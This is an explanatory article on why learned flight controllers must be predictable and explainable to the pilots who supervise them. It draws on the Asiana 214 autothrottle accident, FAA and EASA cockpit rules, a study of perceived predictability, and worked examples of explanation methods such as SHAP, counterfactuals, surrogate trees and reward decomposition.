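# Predictability and explanation as requirements for learned flight automation

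## Flight modes, learned controllers and what an operator has to know

Flight automation is equipment that helps fly an aircraft or advises the people flying it. On an airliner it includes the autopilot, which moves the control surfaces, and the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust. Nearly all of this equipment follows rules that engineers wrote. Learned automation, a newer kind, gets its behaviour from training on data or from trial and error, usually in a simulator. Nobody wrote down the rule that connects a given sensor reading to a given command.

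An operator still has to supervise learned flight automation, whether as a pilot on board, a remote pilot or an air traffic controller. Regulators and engineers ask for the automation to be predictable, meaning that the operator can forecast what it will do, and explainable, meaning that someone can obtain the reasons for what it did. These are different properties, though people often confuse them. A pilot may forecast an autopilot well without being able to give a reason for its behaviour, and a full account of why an aircraft turned left is little help to a pilot who needed to know about the turn ten seconds before it happened.

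### Modes and what pilots do with them

Pilots predict what conventional automation will do largely from its modes. *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for autopilot manufacturers, defines a mode as a system configuration that corresponds to a single behaviour or a set of behaviours. Altitude hold, for example, keeps the aircraft level, and vertical speed mode keeps a chosen rate of climb or descent. The flight mode annunciator, a display in front of each pilot, shows the abbreviated names of the active modes. A pilot who sees the abbreviation for altitude hold can expect level flight until the mode changes.

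Some mode changes happen without a new command from the pilot. A pilot can arm a mode so that it engages once certain conditions hold. For example, with an approach mode armed, the autopilot keeps its present heading until the aircraft meets the runway's radio beam, then turns to follow it. The equipment can also drop back to an earlier or default mode, for instance because it cannot carry out the selected one. The FAA calls this a mode reversion and notes that the crew may not expect it, since they did not ask for it. US airworthiness rules therefore require an indication of the current mode, including armed modes and transitions, and a design that minimises confusion about the system's behaviour.

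Reading a mode's name off the display is easier than knowing what the mode will do. A training committee that advises the FAA argued that calling out mode changes matters less than understanding their consequences and anticipating which mode comes next. When this skill fails, the result is mode confusion, in which the crew expects the behaviour of one mode while the automation is in another, or reads the name correctly but expects the wrong behaviour from that mode.

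### A misread autothrottle: Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 operating as Asiana Airlines flight 214 struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of its 291 passengers died. Cox, who had been one of the accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board, writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that the day was clear and the automation worked as designed.

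The aircraft was too high on its approach, so the pilot flying tried to descend faster by selecting flight level change, a mode that takes the aircraft up or down to the altitude the crew has set. But less than a minute earlier he had set 3,000 feet, the altitude for an abandoned landing. The aircraft was below that, so the autopilot began a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, which put the autothrottle into a mode named HOLD. In HOLD the autothrottle does not control airspeed, and thrust stays at the level the pilot has set with the levers.

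The word HOLD appeared in green on the display in front of each pilot, but none of the three pilots noticed. They believed that the autothrottle was keeping the approach speed of 137 knots, or would automatically restore it if the speed fell too far, but the autothrottle's wake-up feature does not work in HOLD. By Cox's account, the speed fell from 169 to 109 knots, and nobody pushed the throttles forward until 28 seconds after it dropped below 137.

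The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) blamed the crew's handling of the descent and their poor monitoring of airspeed. It traced the loss of automatic speed control to the pilot's "faulty mental model of the airplane's automation logic". It also listed, as a contributing factor, the complexity of systems that Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described inadequately. According to Informa Markets, many of the Boeing 777 pilots whom investigators interviewed did not know that the autothrottle could go dormant, while others knew of the problem and called it the "FLCH trap", after the abbreviation for flight level change.

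This autothrottle had no learned or random components. It displayed the name of its current mode, and an engineer with the design documents could have predicted its behaviour exactly. The crew could not, because a mode name helps people predict behaviour only if they know the rules behind it. Even automation that follows fixed rules can therefore surprise its operators.

### How engineers make a learned controller

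A learned controller, which researchers also call a policy, is a trained function that turns sensor readings into flight commands or advice. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, engineers writing ordinary aviation software define the response to each kind of input and then check that the code produces it. With machine learning, they choose the training data and the training method, and the response depends on statistical relationships in the data.

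Two training methods matter most here. In supervised learning, developers collect many inputs paired with the right outputs, such as camera images of a runway with the aircraft's true position, or recordings of cockpit instruments with the control movements a skilled pilot made at that moment. The function's answers are poor at first. A training program measures how far each answer is from the right one, adjusts the function's internal numbers (its weights) to reduce the error, and repeats this until the errors are small enough on examples not used in training.

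In reinforcement learning, developers don't supply the correct command for each situation. They write a reward, a score that might rise when the aircraft nears its destination and fall when it banks too steeply. The controller issues commands to a simulated aircraft, the simulator calculates how the aircraft responds, and the training program adjusts the controller's weights so that commands that led to high total scores become more likely. After many simulated flights, the controller may fly very well. The developers defined good flying but not the manoeuvres, so they have to watch the aircraft or test the controller to find out what those are.

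A conventional autopilot uses the sensor readings *x* to compute a command *u* = *f*ₘ(*x*), where *m* is the mode, one of a short list, and each *f*ₘ is a rule that engineers wrote. The display shows *m*. A learned controller computes *u* = *f*(*x*; *θ*), where *θ* stands for the weights, which can number in the thousands or millions. This formula has no mode variable *m*. One function can make the aircraft slow down, descend and line up with the runway, and its commands shift with the readings, without a boundary between one kind of behaviour and the next. Some learned controllers do have a memory, but it also consists of numbers, and nobody has given them names that would mean anything to a pilot.

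Learned controllers often lack modes, but designers can add them by training a separate controller for each phase of flight, or by letting the pilot select a goal and displaying it. The pilot then knows which phase or goal is active, but training still determines how the controller behaves within it.

### Mental models and situation awareness

The NTSB's phrase "mental model" is standard in the study of people and machines. An operator's mental model is a working idea of how the automation behaves, used to predict what it will do next. It need not resemble the engineering. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), training guidance for airlines, describes monitoring as a process in which the pilot compares a model of what should be happening with the instruments and mode displays, and acts on any difference. It also calls for training that lets pilots predict what will happen next in given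 circumstances.

Pilots build much of their mental model of the autoflight system by flying rather than in the classroom. William Bramble, the NTSB's human performance investigator on Asiana 214, cited a 2012 study in which 60 percent of the pilots said they had not felt comfortable in their understanding of the system until they had flown the line for about three months. They attributed about 42 percent of their learning to this experience, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. These are pilots' own estimates, but they suggest that pilots learn what to expect even from a rule-based, fully documented system partly by watching it. They would also have to learn the behaviour of a controller with no written rules by watching it.

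The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) tells designers and operators to treat automation as a tool and to avoid words such as "teaming" and "assistant", because describing the system as if it were a person can lead to incorrect mental models of its capabilities. European regulators, however, call one of their categories of AI "human-AI teaming".

Situation awareness is the wider term for an operator's grasp of what is going on. In the 1990s, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided it into three levels that most later work uses: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. The Asiana crew failed at all three. They did not perceive the word HOLD, the pilot flying did not understand what he had done by moving the thrust levers, and the crew projected that the speed would stay at 137 knots.

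In the accident, a wrong projection helped to cause the failure of perception, which does not fit well with treating the levels as a sequence from perception to projection. The pilot monitoring did not detect the low airspeed for about 17 seconds, and the pilot flying did not detect it for at least 24. Bramble's explanation was that expectancy drives where people look, and the crew gave the airspeed less attention because they thought the autothrottle was controlling it. Workload and fatigue also contributed. A bad forecast is therefore worse than a gap in knowledge, because it also keeps pilots from checking the reading that would have corrected it.

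Predictability bears most directly on projection. An explanation feeds understanding in the first place, and may or may not improve the forecast.

### What flies in 2026 and what only advises

In airline service, AI does not fly the aircraft. It works mostly behind the scenes, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How AI is already changing commercial aviation*, suggesting routes from weather, traffic and fuel data, identifying parts that may soon need repair, and examining images of the airframe for damage. Dispatchers and technicians have time to check this advice and can ignore it. Aircraft makers are also testing computer vision to help with diversions, landing and taxiing, with the crew always in the loop, according to Fliegerfaust's *AI in commercial aviation* (2025).

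AI systems that advise pilots in the cockpit are also at the demonstration stage. In September 2026 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) showed ten AI systems it picked from 50 submissions. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes one of them, FOR-DEC AI from Kairós Aeroespacial, which helps a crew organise information, compare options and identify what is uncertain, while the pilot makes the decision.

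Military test aircraft have gone much further. D'Urso's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports that AI agents in the United States controlled the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, through 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights. The agents used data from an infrared sensor, and a T-38 jet served as a target, according to Ryan's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (2026). The X-62 is one of a kind, but the US military research agency DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was also controlling an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet. A human was "on the loop", meaning that a person supervises and can step in but does not approve each action. In France, Dassault Aviation flew two AI cockpit algorithms on its Rafale fighter to prepare for a version planned for the 2030s, as AirPro News' *Dassault Aviation Flight-Tests Sovereign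 AI on Rafale Fighter* (2026) reports.

Civil rules are also covering advice first and control later. EASA's first proposed AI regulation, from November 2025, covers systems that assist people or work together with them. It applies to supervised learning and to unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without being given right answers. Reinforcement learning will be added later, according to the agency's text in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. In June 2026 EASA (2026) published a draft concept paper that includes reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the human may be remote or absent. A concept paper is guidance, not law, so European rule-writing has advanced least on reinforcement learning, the training method that produces the least familiar flying.

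### Who asks for predictability and who asks for explanation

The demand for predictability comes mainly from the people responsible for operators in flight. The FAA's 2025 framework says that a pilot must be able to predict system behaviour "with sufficient time to intervene", and that the behaviour should be predictable and unambiguous to the pilot, however complex the system is. US and European airworthiness rules already require this of cockpit equipment. In what the FAA calls supervised automation (a term unrelated to supervised learning), the pilot monitors a task and must be ready to take it over. The pilot therefore has to recognise undesired performance, which is hard without some idea of what the desired performance looks like. When the automation is fully autonomous, the pilot has no means of performing the task, so predicting the system's behaviour cannot help the pilot take over.

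A more mixed group asks for explainability. Engineers want it because they can trace ordinary software's output back through the program's logic but cannot do that with a trained model. Military & Aerospace Electronics describes explanation tools as a way for developers to investigate unexpected results, and for regulators to decide whether they can trust a system in more dangerous work. EASA's guidance sets objectives for explanations to operators as well as engineers. Kairós says that FOR-DEC AI is meant to make its reasoning traceable to the flight crew. An engineer with a test result may have weeks to read such reasoning and a crew weighing a diversion may have several minutes, but the Asiana pilots had 28 seconds.

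## What it means for automation to be predictable

Predictability describes how well a particular observer can forecast what a particular system will do. The autothrottle on Asiana 214 was predictable to an engineer with the design documents, but not to the three pilots in the cockpit. A claim about predictability also means little unless it specifies how far ahead the forecast reaches and how accurate it must be.

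### Observer, horizon and tolerance

Suppose that a pilot is watching a learned controller fly an approach and forecasts the airspeed *h* seconds from now. Call the forecast *ŷ*, the speed that the aircraft actually reaches *y*, and the largest acceptable error *ε*. The controller's predictability, for that pilot, is the probability that the forecast falls within the tolerance:

*P*(*h*, *ε*) = Pr( |*ŷ* − *y*| ≤ *ε* )

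The probability covers a stated range of flying conditions. The forecast horizon and error tolerance have to come from the pilot's task, because almost anyone can forecast an airliner's speed one second ahead to within 20 knots, and nobody can forecast it ten minutes ahead to within a tenth of a knot. The horizon must be long enough for the pilot to notice a problem and act. The tolerance is the largest error that still leaves the pilot's plan safe. The Asiana crew expected the speed to stay at 137 knots, but it fell more than 25 knots below that, which is far too large an error for a landing.

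*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines a system's unpredictability more generally, as the average penalty incurred by the best predictor in a family with a limited budget of time, data, memory or computing power. The definition fixes this family first because some things look unpredictable until someone finds a better method or thinks harder. A crew's budget is only a few seconds, a few instruments and what they remember from training. An unlimited budget would make any deterministic system perfectly predictable in theory, but that doesn't help the crew. A real crew may also do worse than the best crew could in the same few seconds, and training can narrow that gap.

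### How a good average hides poor forecasts

Suppose two learned controllers, K and L, fly approaches in a simulator. An instructor stops the simulator 1,000 times for each controller and each time asks the pilot to forecast the airspeed ten seconds later, to within 5 knots. For each controller, 900 of the stops come in ordinary conditions and 100 near the edge of the flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and manoeuvres in which the aircraft can fly safely.

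| Conditions | Forecasts per controller | Within 5 knots, controller K | Within 5 knots, controller L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 882 (98%) | 810 (90%) |
| Near the edge | 100 | 40 (40%) | 90 (90%) |
| All | 1,000 | 922 (92.2%) | 900 (90%) |

K has the better average, but 60 of the 78 wrong forecasts for K come from the tenth of the flying near the edge, where an unexpected loss of speed leaves the least room to recover. A pilot who has to supervise the controller is probably better off with L. The average also depends on what the instructor chooses to test. If only one stop in 100 were near the edge, K would score 97.4 percent with the same controller and the same pilots.

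The percentages also don't measure how sure the pilots were. Suppose two pilots are each right in 40 percent of their forecasts near the edge, but one is always 95 percent sure and the other only 40 percent sure. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* suggests several penalties, including the Brier score, which would differ for these two pilots. In its simplest form, it is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a correct forecast as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The overconfident pilot scores 0.54 and the other 0.24, where lower is better. Confidence matters in a cockpit because a pilot who knows a forecast is unreliable has a reason to keep checking the airspeed.

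*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* also uses six imaginary self-driving cars to show how an average can mislead. All six average 62.5 percent in performance. One car's performance depends on how winding the road is, another's depends on fog, and two others' depend on both. The last two follow no simple pattern. An owner who knows that a car does badly in fog can leave it at home on foggy days, so even a system with serious weaknesses can be useful if people know when it will do badly. The paper's term for the conditions in which people can expect a system to work is its validity envelope.

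That framework is about forecasting whether a system will succeed, not what it will do. A pilot may be confident that a controller will land the aircraft safely without knowing which way it will turn next. Predictability also does not guarantee good performance. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) separates predictability from reliability because a failure can be predictable. For example, a controller that stalled the aircraft on every approach would be very predictable. A controller therefore needs to be predictable in addition to flying well.

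### Mutual predictability

The idea that people need to predict the machines they work with is older than learned controllers. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) draws on how people work together. It argues that participants in joint work must agree to work together, be able to predict one another's actions, be able to redirect one another, and share enough knowledge and assumptions to understand one another's signals. Prediction matters because people can plan their own actions only when they know what the others will do.

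Members of skilled teams learn to predict one another through long experience. Organisations with high staff turnover lack that experience, so they rely on written procedures. An autopilot's modes work rather like written procedures, since a pilot can look up what altitude hold does. Without modes, pilots have to rely much more on experience to predict what the autopilot will do.

Klein and colleagues wanted predictability to be mutual, so that automation could also anticipate what its operators would do. But they noted that automation that adapts to its operator may become harder for the operator to predict, and operators may then be reluctant to change their own habits to suit it. They also described automation that compensates for trouble without showing it, for example when ice on one wing makes the lift uneven. The crew sees steady flight until the automation is close to its limit, and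 may then take over too late or be unprepared for the disturbance. The crew's forecasts of how the automation will behave are therefore excellent in ordinary conditions but fail suddenly near that limit.

The article argues from earlier research rather than reporting an experiment. It treats automation as a teammate, which the FAA now discourages, but the case for predictability doesn't depend on that view. A pilot has to plan around an autopilot's next action even if the autopilot is only a tool.

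### What the airworthiness rules require

The law already requires cockpit equipment on airliners and other large aeroplanes to be predictable. In the US, section 25.1302 of the federal airworthiness standards covers equipment that pilots use from their seats. Paragraph (c) requires any behaviour relevant to operating the aircraft to be "predictable and unambiguous", and requires a design that lets the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. EASA's rule, CS 25.1302(c), has the same wording.

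The wording originated with an advisory committee that the FAA asked to study how cockpit design contributes to crew errors. The committee reported in 2004. EASA adopted the requirements in 2006, and the FAA followed with a final rule in 2013.

On the same day, the FAA published AC 25.1302-1 (2013), which gives guidance on how to comply. According to the AC, a trained crew should have enough information about the effects of their actions, or of a changing situation, to know what the system will do in foreseeable circumstances. They should also be able to tell what it is doing "and why".

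The word "why" in the predictability rule does not necessarily require the equipment to explain itself. The FAA distinguishes the behaviour that a crew perceives from the logic inside the equipment, much of which the crew does not need to know. Pilots need to know how to use a software-driven system and what its limits are, but not its computer code. A sufficient "why" might be that the aircraft is turning because the pilot armed the approach mode and the aircraft has now reached the runway's radio beam. Anyone who knows the modes can work out that reason without help from the machine.

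The FAA does not apply the requirement to systems that need little or no human interaction, such as digital engine controls and yaw dampers, which suppress an aircraft's side-to-side swings. Pilots do not try to predict each small movement of a yaw damper. Because the requirement depends on the crew's part in the task rather than on how engineers built the equipment, a learned controller that did only a yaw damper's job would probably fall outside paragraph (c), while one that chose the descent path under a pilot's supervision would fall within it.

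Neither the US nor the European rule specifies a horizon, a tolerance or a minimum probability. During the FAA's consultation, the aircraft maker Cessna objected that regulators had little experience with such "highly subjective criteria" and that different offices would reach different conclusions. The FAA replied that having no criteria led to differences, and that it expected methods of showing compliance to improve with experience.

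The manufacturer can use five kinds of evidence to show compliance:

- a statement that the design is similar to one already approved
- a description of the design
- calculation or analysis
- evaluations, which the manufacturer carries out in a mock-up, a simulator or an aircraft
- tests, which need equipment that matches the final design and an FAA official present

More novel and complex features generally get more scrutiny, but the FAA considers it infeasible to set a limit on how often crews may make errors in these trials. It also warns that a trial without errors may only mean that the scenarios were too simple. Evaluators who flew controller K only in ordinary conditions would be using scenarios that were too simple.

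### The FAA's 2025 framework

The FAA's 2025 framework repeats the phrase "predictable and unambiguous" for highly automated aircraft of every kind, including drones and air taxis, which section 25.1302 does not cover. The framework is a set of guiding principles with no legal force of its own. It classifies automation task by task, because one aircraft may automate some tasks fully and others hardly at all. Besides supervised and autonomous automation, it includes assistive automation, which helps a pilot who is performing the task, and alternative automation. Alternative automation performs the task without supervision but may do so only in some conditions, and the pilot performs it in the others.

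The pilot needs to forecast different things in these categories, though the FAA does not spell this out. A pilot supervising automation needs to know what it will do over the next few seconds. With alternative automation, the pilot mainly needs to know when conditions will exceed what it can handle (its validity envelope).

The FAA also tells designers to reduce the number of modes, settings and combinations that a pilot has to manage, without letting this simplicity hide the underlying complexity. A learned controller could easily reduce the number of modes but still hide its complexity. If it had no modes, the pilot would have very little to manage but also very little basis for predicting its behavior. The framework mentions machine learning only as one of the technologies likely to speed up automation, and sets no separate test of predictability for it.

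### Applying the rule to a learned controller

The wording of 25.1302(c) does not depend on modes. It concerns behaviour as the crew perceives it, so a manufacturer could in principle comply even if no one can interpret the controller's weights. The controller meets the requirement if trained pilots can predict its behaviour well enough and can intervene when they need to.

The FAA's guidance is harder to apply to a controller without modes, because much of it was written with modes in mind. It advises designers to always display the current mode and to make the crew aware of any change that they did not command, but such a controller has no mode to display. The FAA also wants displays to show the future states that the automation has scheduled, so that the crew can answer the question "What is it going to do next?" A flight management system, which stores the planned route, can show the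 next turn. A controller that works out each command from the latest sensor readings has no such schedule, although a computer could run the controller forward in a simulation and display the result.

Several of the five kinds of evidence also lose much of their value. A statement of similarity has little to refer to until regulators have approved comparable learned controllers, and even then, two controllers with the same structure can fly differently after separate training. A design description can give the training data, the reward and the size of the network, but a pilot couldn't use these to predict what the aircraft will do on a gusty approach. Engineers can go through a conventional autopilot's list of modes and the transitions between them, but for a learned one they have to sample the flight envelope.

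The rule can therefore cover a learned controller, but most of the proof would have to come from evaluations and tests in which pilots try to predict what it will do. For each part of the flight envelope, including the edge, evaluators would then need a prediction horizon, an error tolerance and a minimum success rate, none of which the rule specifies. Agreeing on these values would also partly answer Cessna's complaint about subjectivity.

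European regulators have left the details for a later stage. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that EASA's November 2025 proposal includes general guidance on human factors for AI. According to Unmanned Airspace, EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to add this framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

### Feeling able to predict

Asking pilots whether a controller feels predictable would be easier than collecting hundreds of forecasts, but Schuff, Adel and Vu give a reason to be careful with such ratings in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026). They developed a questionnaire that measures how well people feel they can predict a system, and compared the answers with how well people actually predicted one.

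The questionnaire has six statements, such as "The system behaves in a predictable manner", which people rate from 1 to 7. The statements cover whether the person has seen enough of the system, whether it behaves consistently, and whether the person can tell overall what it will do. Answers on the three were so closely related that one average score was enough.

The first study tested the questionnaire on 200 people recruited online. Participants saw examples from a fictional classifier that sorted coloured shapes into class A or class B. The five versions of the task differed in how many examples people saw and how consistently the classifier treated identical shapes. Participants predicted its answers for three shapes and then rated the statements. Differences between versions accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores, but participants did not notice some of the smaller differences.

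The second study used a working classifier and another 200 people. The classifier judged whether a restaurant review was positive or negative by adding up a score for each word. It handled negation badly and labeled "Wasn't good..." as positive. Participants saw 20 examples, half of which the classifier got wrong, and then predicted its answers for new sentences.

Six groups of 25 people used a version with no randomness. Some groups got no explanation, some saw a heatmap that highlighted the most influential words, and some saw the same information as a bar chart. Half of these groups could also type in their own sentences and see the result. Two more groups of 25 got no explanation and used a version that added a medium or high level of random noise to the word scores.

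The type of explanation changed how predictable people found the classifier, but had no detectable effect on how well they predicted it. People who saw heatmaps rated it as more predictable than people who saw bar charts, even though the two displays contained the same information. The main contrast was between these two displays, so the study does not show that an explanation generally makes a system feel more predictable than none.

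Noise had the opposite pattern. At both noise levels, people predicted clearly worse than without noise, but their ratings did not fall detectably. Two of the example sentences appeared twice to give people a chance to notice inconsistent answers.

In the second study, the simple correlation between ratings and correct predictions was only 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match. But once the researchers accounted for trust and several other factors, people who gave higher ratings predicted somewhat better. People who trusted the classifier more were worse at predicting it.

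Schuff and colleagues suggest that participants relied on their own sense of whether a review was positive and mistook this for knowledge of the classifier. They had no such opinion about the shapes in the first study. Klein and colleagues similarly remark that people often guess what teammates are thinking from their own thoughts, and that this works poorly with machines. Pilots could make the same mistake, since they have firm ideas about how to fly an approach and may expect an automated controller to fly it the same way.

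These were text and shape classifiers, though, and the participants were lay people with no training on the system and nothing at stake. Pilots spend hours in simulators, where they can find out that a forecast was wrong. The researchers do not claim that effects of the same size would appear in higher-stakes settings. Unlike most explanations of learned systems, the ones in the study gave the classifier's actual rule. But they showed only how much each word mattered, not whether it pushed the answer towards positive or negative, so a fuller explanation might have helped people predict better. The study is a stronger warning about ratings than about explanations. Evaluators who want to know whether pilots can predict a controller should have them commit to forecasts and check these against what the aircraft does.

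## What an explanation is and when it can reach the operator

The explanations in Schuff and colleagues' experiment gave the actual rule of a simple classifier. A learned controller with thousands of weights has no rule short enough to show on a display, so engineers have to either compute an explanation from the finished controller or design the controller so that each decision comes with one.

EASA's *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, 2024) defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with appropriate detail and timing, on how an application produces its results. By that definition, a correct explanation that reaches a pilot too late is inadequate for the pilot, though it may suit an engineer.

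### The subject and timing of an explanation

Suppose a learned controller is landing an airliner while a pilot supervises. At 800 feet the controller abandons the landing and climbs, which pilots call a go-around. The pilot may want to know why it did so on this approach, which is a question about one output. An explanation could instead cover the controller's general strategy, such as when it tends to go around, or the limits of its competence, such as the winds in which nobody should rely on it.

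EASA distinguishes explanations of a whole trained model from explanations of a single output. It expects the first to serve mainly developers, certification authorities and investigators, and considers the second simpler and easier for pilots and controllers to use. But knowing the reason for one go-around gives a pilot limited help in predicting the next, because the pilot still has to work out how far that reason applies to other approaches. An explanation of the automation's general strategy would help more, if anyone could make it short and accurate enough to learn.

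The limits of a system's competence need less explaining. EASA wants a system to indicate a confidence level for its output and to monitor whether its inputs are still inside the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it is approved to work. A warning that the wind has left this range lets the pilot know when to stop relying on the controller, without explaining the controller's reasoning.

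During training, an instructor can spend hours explaining the automation's strategy and limits, but cannot explain the particular go-around that a pilot will meet next month. Shortly before an action, the automation can show a preview of its next move, with or without a reason. During the action, the pilot has to take in any explanation while watching the speed and the flight path. Afterwards, the crew may have several minutes to consider an explanation, and accident investigators have months.

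### Plausible and faithful explanations

A plausible explanation convinces a competent person, while a faithful one gives the actual cause of the output. Suppose the display gives high speed and a tailwind as the reasons for the go-around. Any pilot would accept this, because both increase the runway needed to land. But if the controller also uses a camera and was actually reacting to a cloud's shadow on the runway, the pilot would expect a go-around on the next fast approach, which might not happen, and would not expect one at normal speed on a partly cloudy day.

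Engineers can test an explanation by changing one input at a time. If they remove the shadow from the recorded image, run the controller again and find that it now lands, the explanation on the display was unfaithful. An explanation must also be usable, and no pilot could use a printout of every multiplication inside the network, even though it would be perfectly faithful.

The following comparison of the main methods uses invented numbers and assumes that there was no shadow. The aircraft was 15 knots too fast and had a 12-knot tailwind. The controller computes a go-around score between 0 and 1 and abandons the landing when the score passes 0.5. On this approach the score was 0.90.

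### Feature attribution

Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. One common version, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. The program replaces some inputs with typical values, runs the controller again and records how the score changes. Suppose that it gets these scores:

- normal speed and no tailwind: 0.10
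- high speed only: 0.30
- tailwind only: 0.20
- high speed and tailwind: 0.90

The Shapley value of an input is the average change it makes over every order in which the program could add the inputs:

speed: ½ × [(0.30 − 0.10) + (0.90 − 0.20)] = 0.45

tailwind: ½ × [(0.20 − 0.10) + (0.90 − 0.30)] = 0.35

Together these account for the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.90. A pilot could read the two numbers in a second or two but might draw the wrong conclusion from them. If high speed adds 0.45, the pilot would expect a fast approach without a tailwind to score 0.55, enough for a go-around. It actually scores 0.30, and the controller lands. The arithmetic is correct and every score came from the controller, but the two numbers don't show that speed and tailwind mattered mostly in combination.

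An exact calculation for *n* inputs needs 2ⁿ runs. With 20 inputs that is just over a million runs, which take about 105 seconds if each takes a tenth of a millisecond. Programs therefore usually estimate the values from a sample of combinations, which can take well under a second but adds some error.

Averaging the size of SHAP values over many cases gives a rough picture of which inputs matter in general. *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence for ATM*, from the air traffic management project SafeOPS, used SHAP both for this and to explain single cases.

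### Saliency maps

When the input is a camera image, a program can produce a saliency map, or heatmap, which colours each pixel by its influence on the output. In the simplest version, the program calculates how much the go-around score would change if that pixel alone became slightly brighter. This takes one backward pass through the network, which is roughly as much work as computing the score, so a cockpit computer could produce such maps continuously. Another version blurs one patch of the image at a time and reruns the network, which takes 400 runs for a grid of 20 by 20 patches.

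The map is harder to interpret than to produce. If the near end of the runway is highlighted, the pilot learns that the controller's score depends on that part of the image. The map doesn't show whether the runway seemed too close, too far to the left or partly hidden.

Researchers also have trouble showing that these maps are faithful. According to *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026), nobody can confirm that a heatmap shows a deep network's true reason for a decision, because nobody knows that reason. The paper proposes testing explanation methods against a system whose workings are fully known, a version of an old Atari games console.

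In a 2020 paper, Atrey, Clary and Jensen tested explanations that other researchers had based on saliency maps of learned agents playing Atari games. They altered the games and checked whether the explanations still held. In Breakout, for example, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, they mirrored the wall. The explanations often failed, and many were too vague for any test to refute. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but don't explain it.

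*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) agrees that researchers have used the maps mainly for exploration, and tries to make them a more systematic tool. It cites a 2021 study in which, as game-playing agents improved, the parts of the screen that mattered to them came to resemble the parts that human players look at. This resemblance makes the maps more plausible to people, but it is weaker evidence that the maps are faithful, because human eye movements don't record what the network computed.

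### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have produced a different output. For a controller *f* with current inputs *x*, the program searches for the inputs *x′* closest to *x* for which *f*(*x′*) differs from *f*(*x*). On the example approach, it might report that the controller would have landed if the tailwind had been 7 knots instead of 12.

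The search may take hundreds or thousands of runs, so it could finish within a second for a small controller but take much longer for one that processes images. The result fits in one sentence, and anyone can check that it is true of the controller by running the controller on the changed inputs. It also shows the pilot part of the boundary between landing and going around, which is more useful for forecasting than a list of influential inputs.

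However, there may be many such changes. Flying 6 knots slower might also have led to a landing, and the program needs some rule for deciding whether 6 knots of airspeed is a larger change than 5 knots of wind. It also has to reject combinations of inputs that are impossible for an aircraft. The 7-knot boundary holds only while the other inputs stay the same. At a higher speed, the controller might go around in a lighter tailwind.

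Researchers can also vary the action instead of the inputs. *Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (2025) compared the actions that a simulated fighter agent chose with alternatives. Each comparison used the average reward over 1,000 episodes. When the agent chose to shoot, shooting earned a higher average reward than the alternatives would have. This is evidence that the agent chose well, but it doesn't identify what in the situation led the network to shoot, and an average over so many episodes doesn't explain one particular shot.

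### Surrogate decision trees

A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the controller. Engineers run the controller in, say, 50,000 simulated situations and record what it does. They then train a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to reproduce those actions. One branch might predict a go-around if the aircraft is more than 10 knots fast and the tailwind is above 8 knots.

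A surrogate tree is built before the flight, so it doesn't matter much whether building it takes minutes or days. Pilots can study a small tree in training, and during the flight a computer can almost instantly find the branch that applies. Of the methods here, a surrogate tree comes closest to giving pilots the written rules that a conventional autopilot has.

But the tree only imitates the controller, and the two can disagree. On the example approach with a 7.5-knot tailwind, the tree predicts a landing, but the controller goes around because its boundary is at 7 knots. Engineers can measure how often the two agree, but a high average can again hide disagreements near the edge of the flight envelope. Adding branches usually improves agreement but makes the tree harder to learn. For example, a tree with ten yes-or-no questions in a row can have 1,024 different paths.

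Developers can avoid the mismatch by making the decision tree itself the controller. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers work of this kind. The tree then describes the controller's rule exactly, but a tree small enough to read may not fly the aircraft as well as a network.

### Reward decomposition

Reward decomposition applies to controllers that developers train by reinforcement learning. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) describes the idea. Developers normally add everything they care about into one reward, but they can also keep the parts separate and give each a name. If *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *C* is the set of named parts, then

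*R*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *R*_c(*s*, *a*), summed over each part *c* in *C*

The controller learns a value *Q*_c(*s*, *a*) for every part, which estimates how much of that reward will follow in the long run if it takes action *a* now. It adds these values and chooses the action with the highest total. Suppose that the controller in the example worked this way:

| Part of the reward | Continue the landing | Go around |
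|---|---|---|
| Runway margin | −60 | −5 |
| Fuel | −5 | −20 |
| Delay | 0 | −15 |
| Total | −65 | −40 |

Going around has the higher total because it scores 30 points lower on fuel and delay but 55 points higher on runway margin. A display could show these values as pairs of bars without further computation, because the controller has already calculated them to make its choice.

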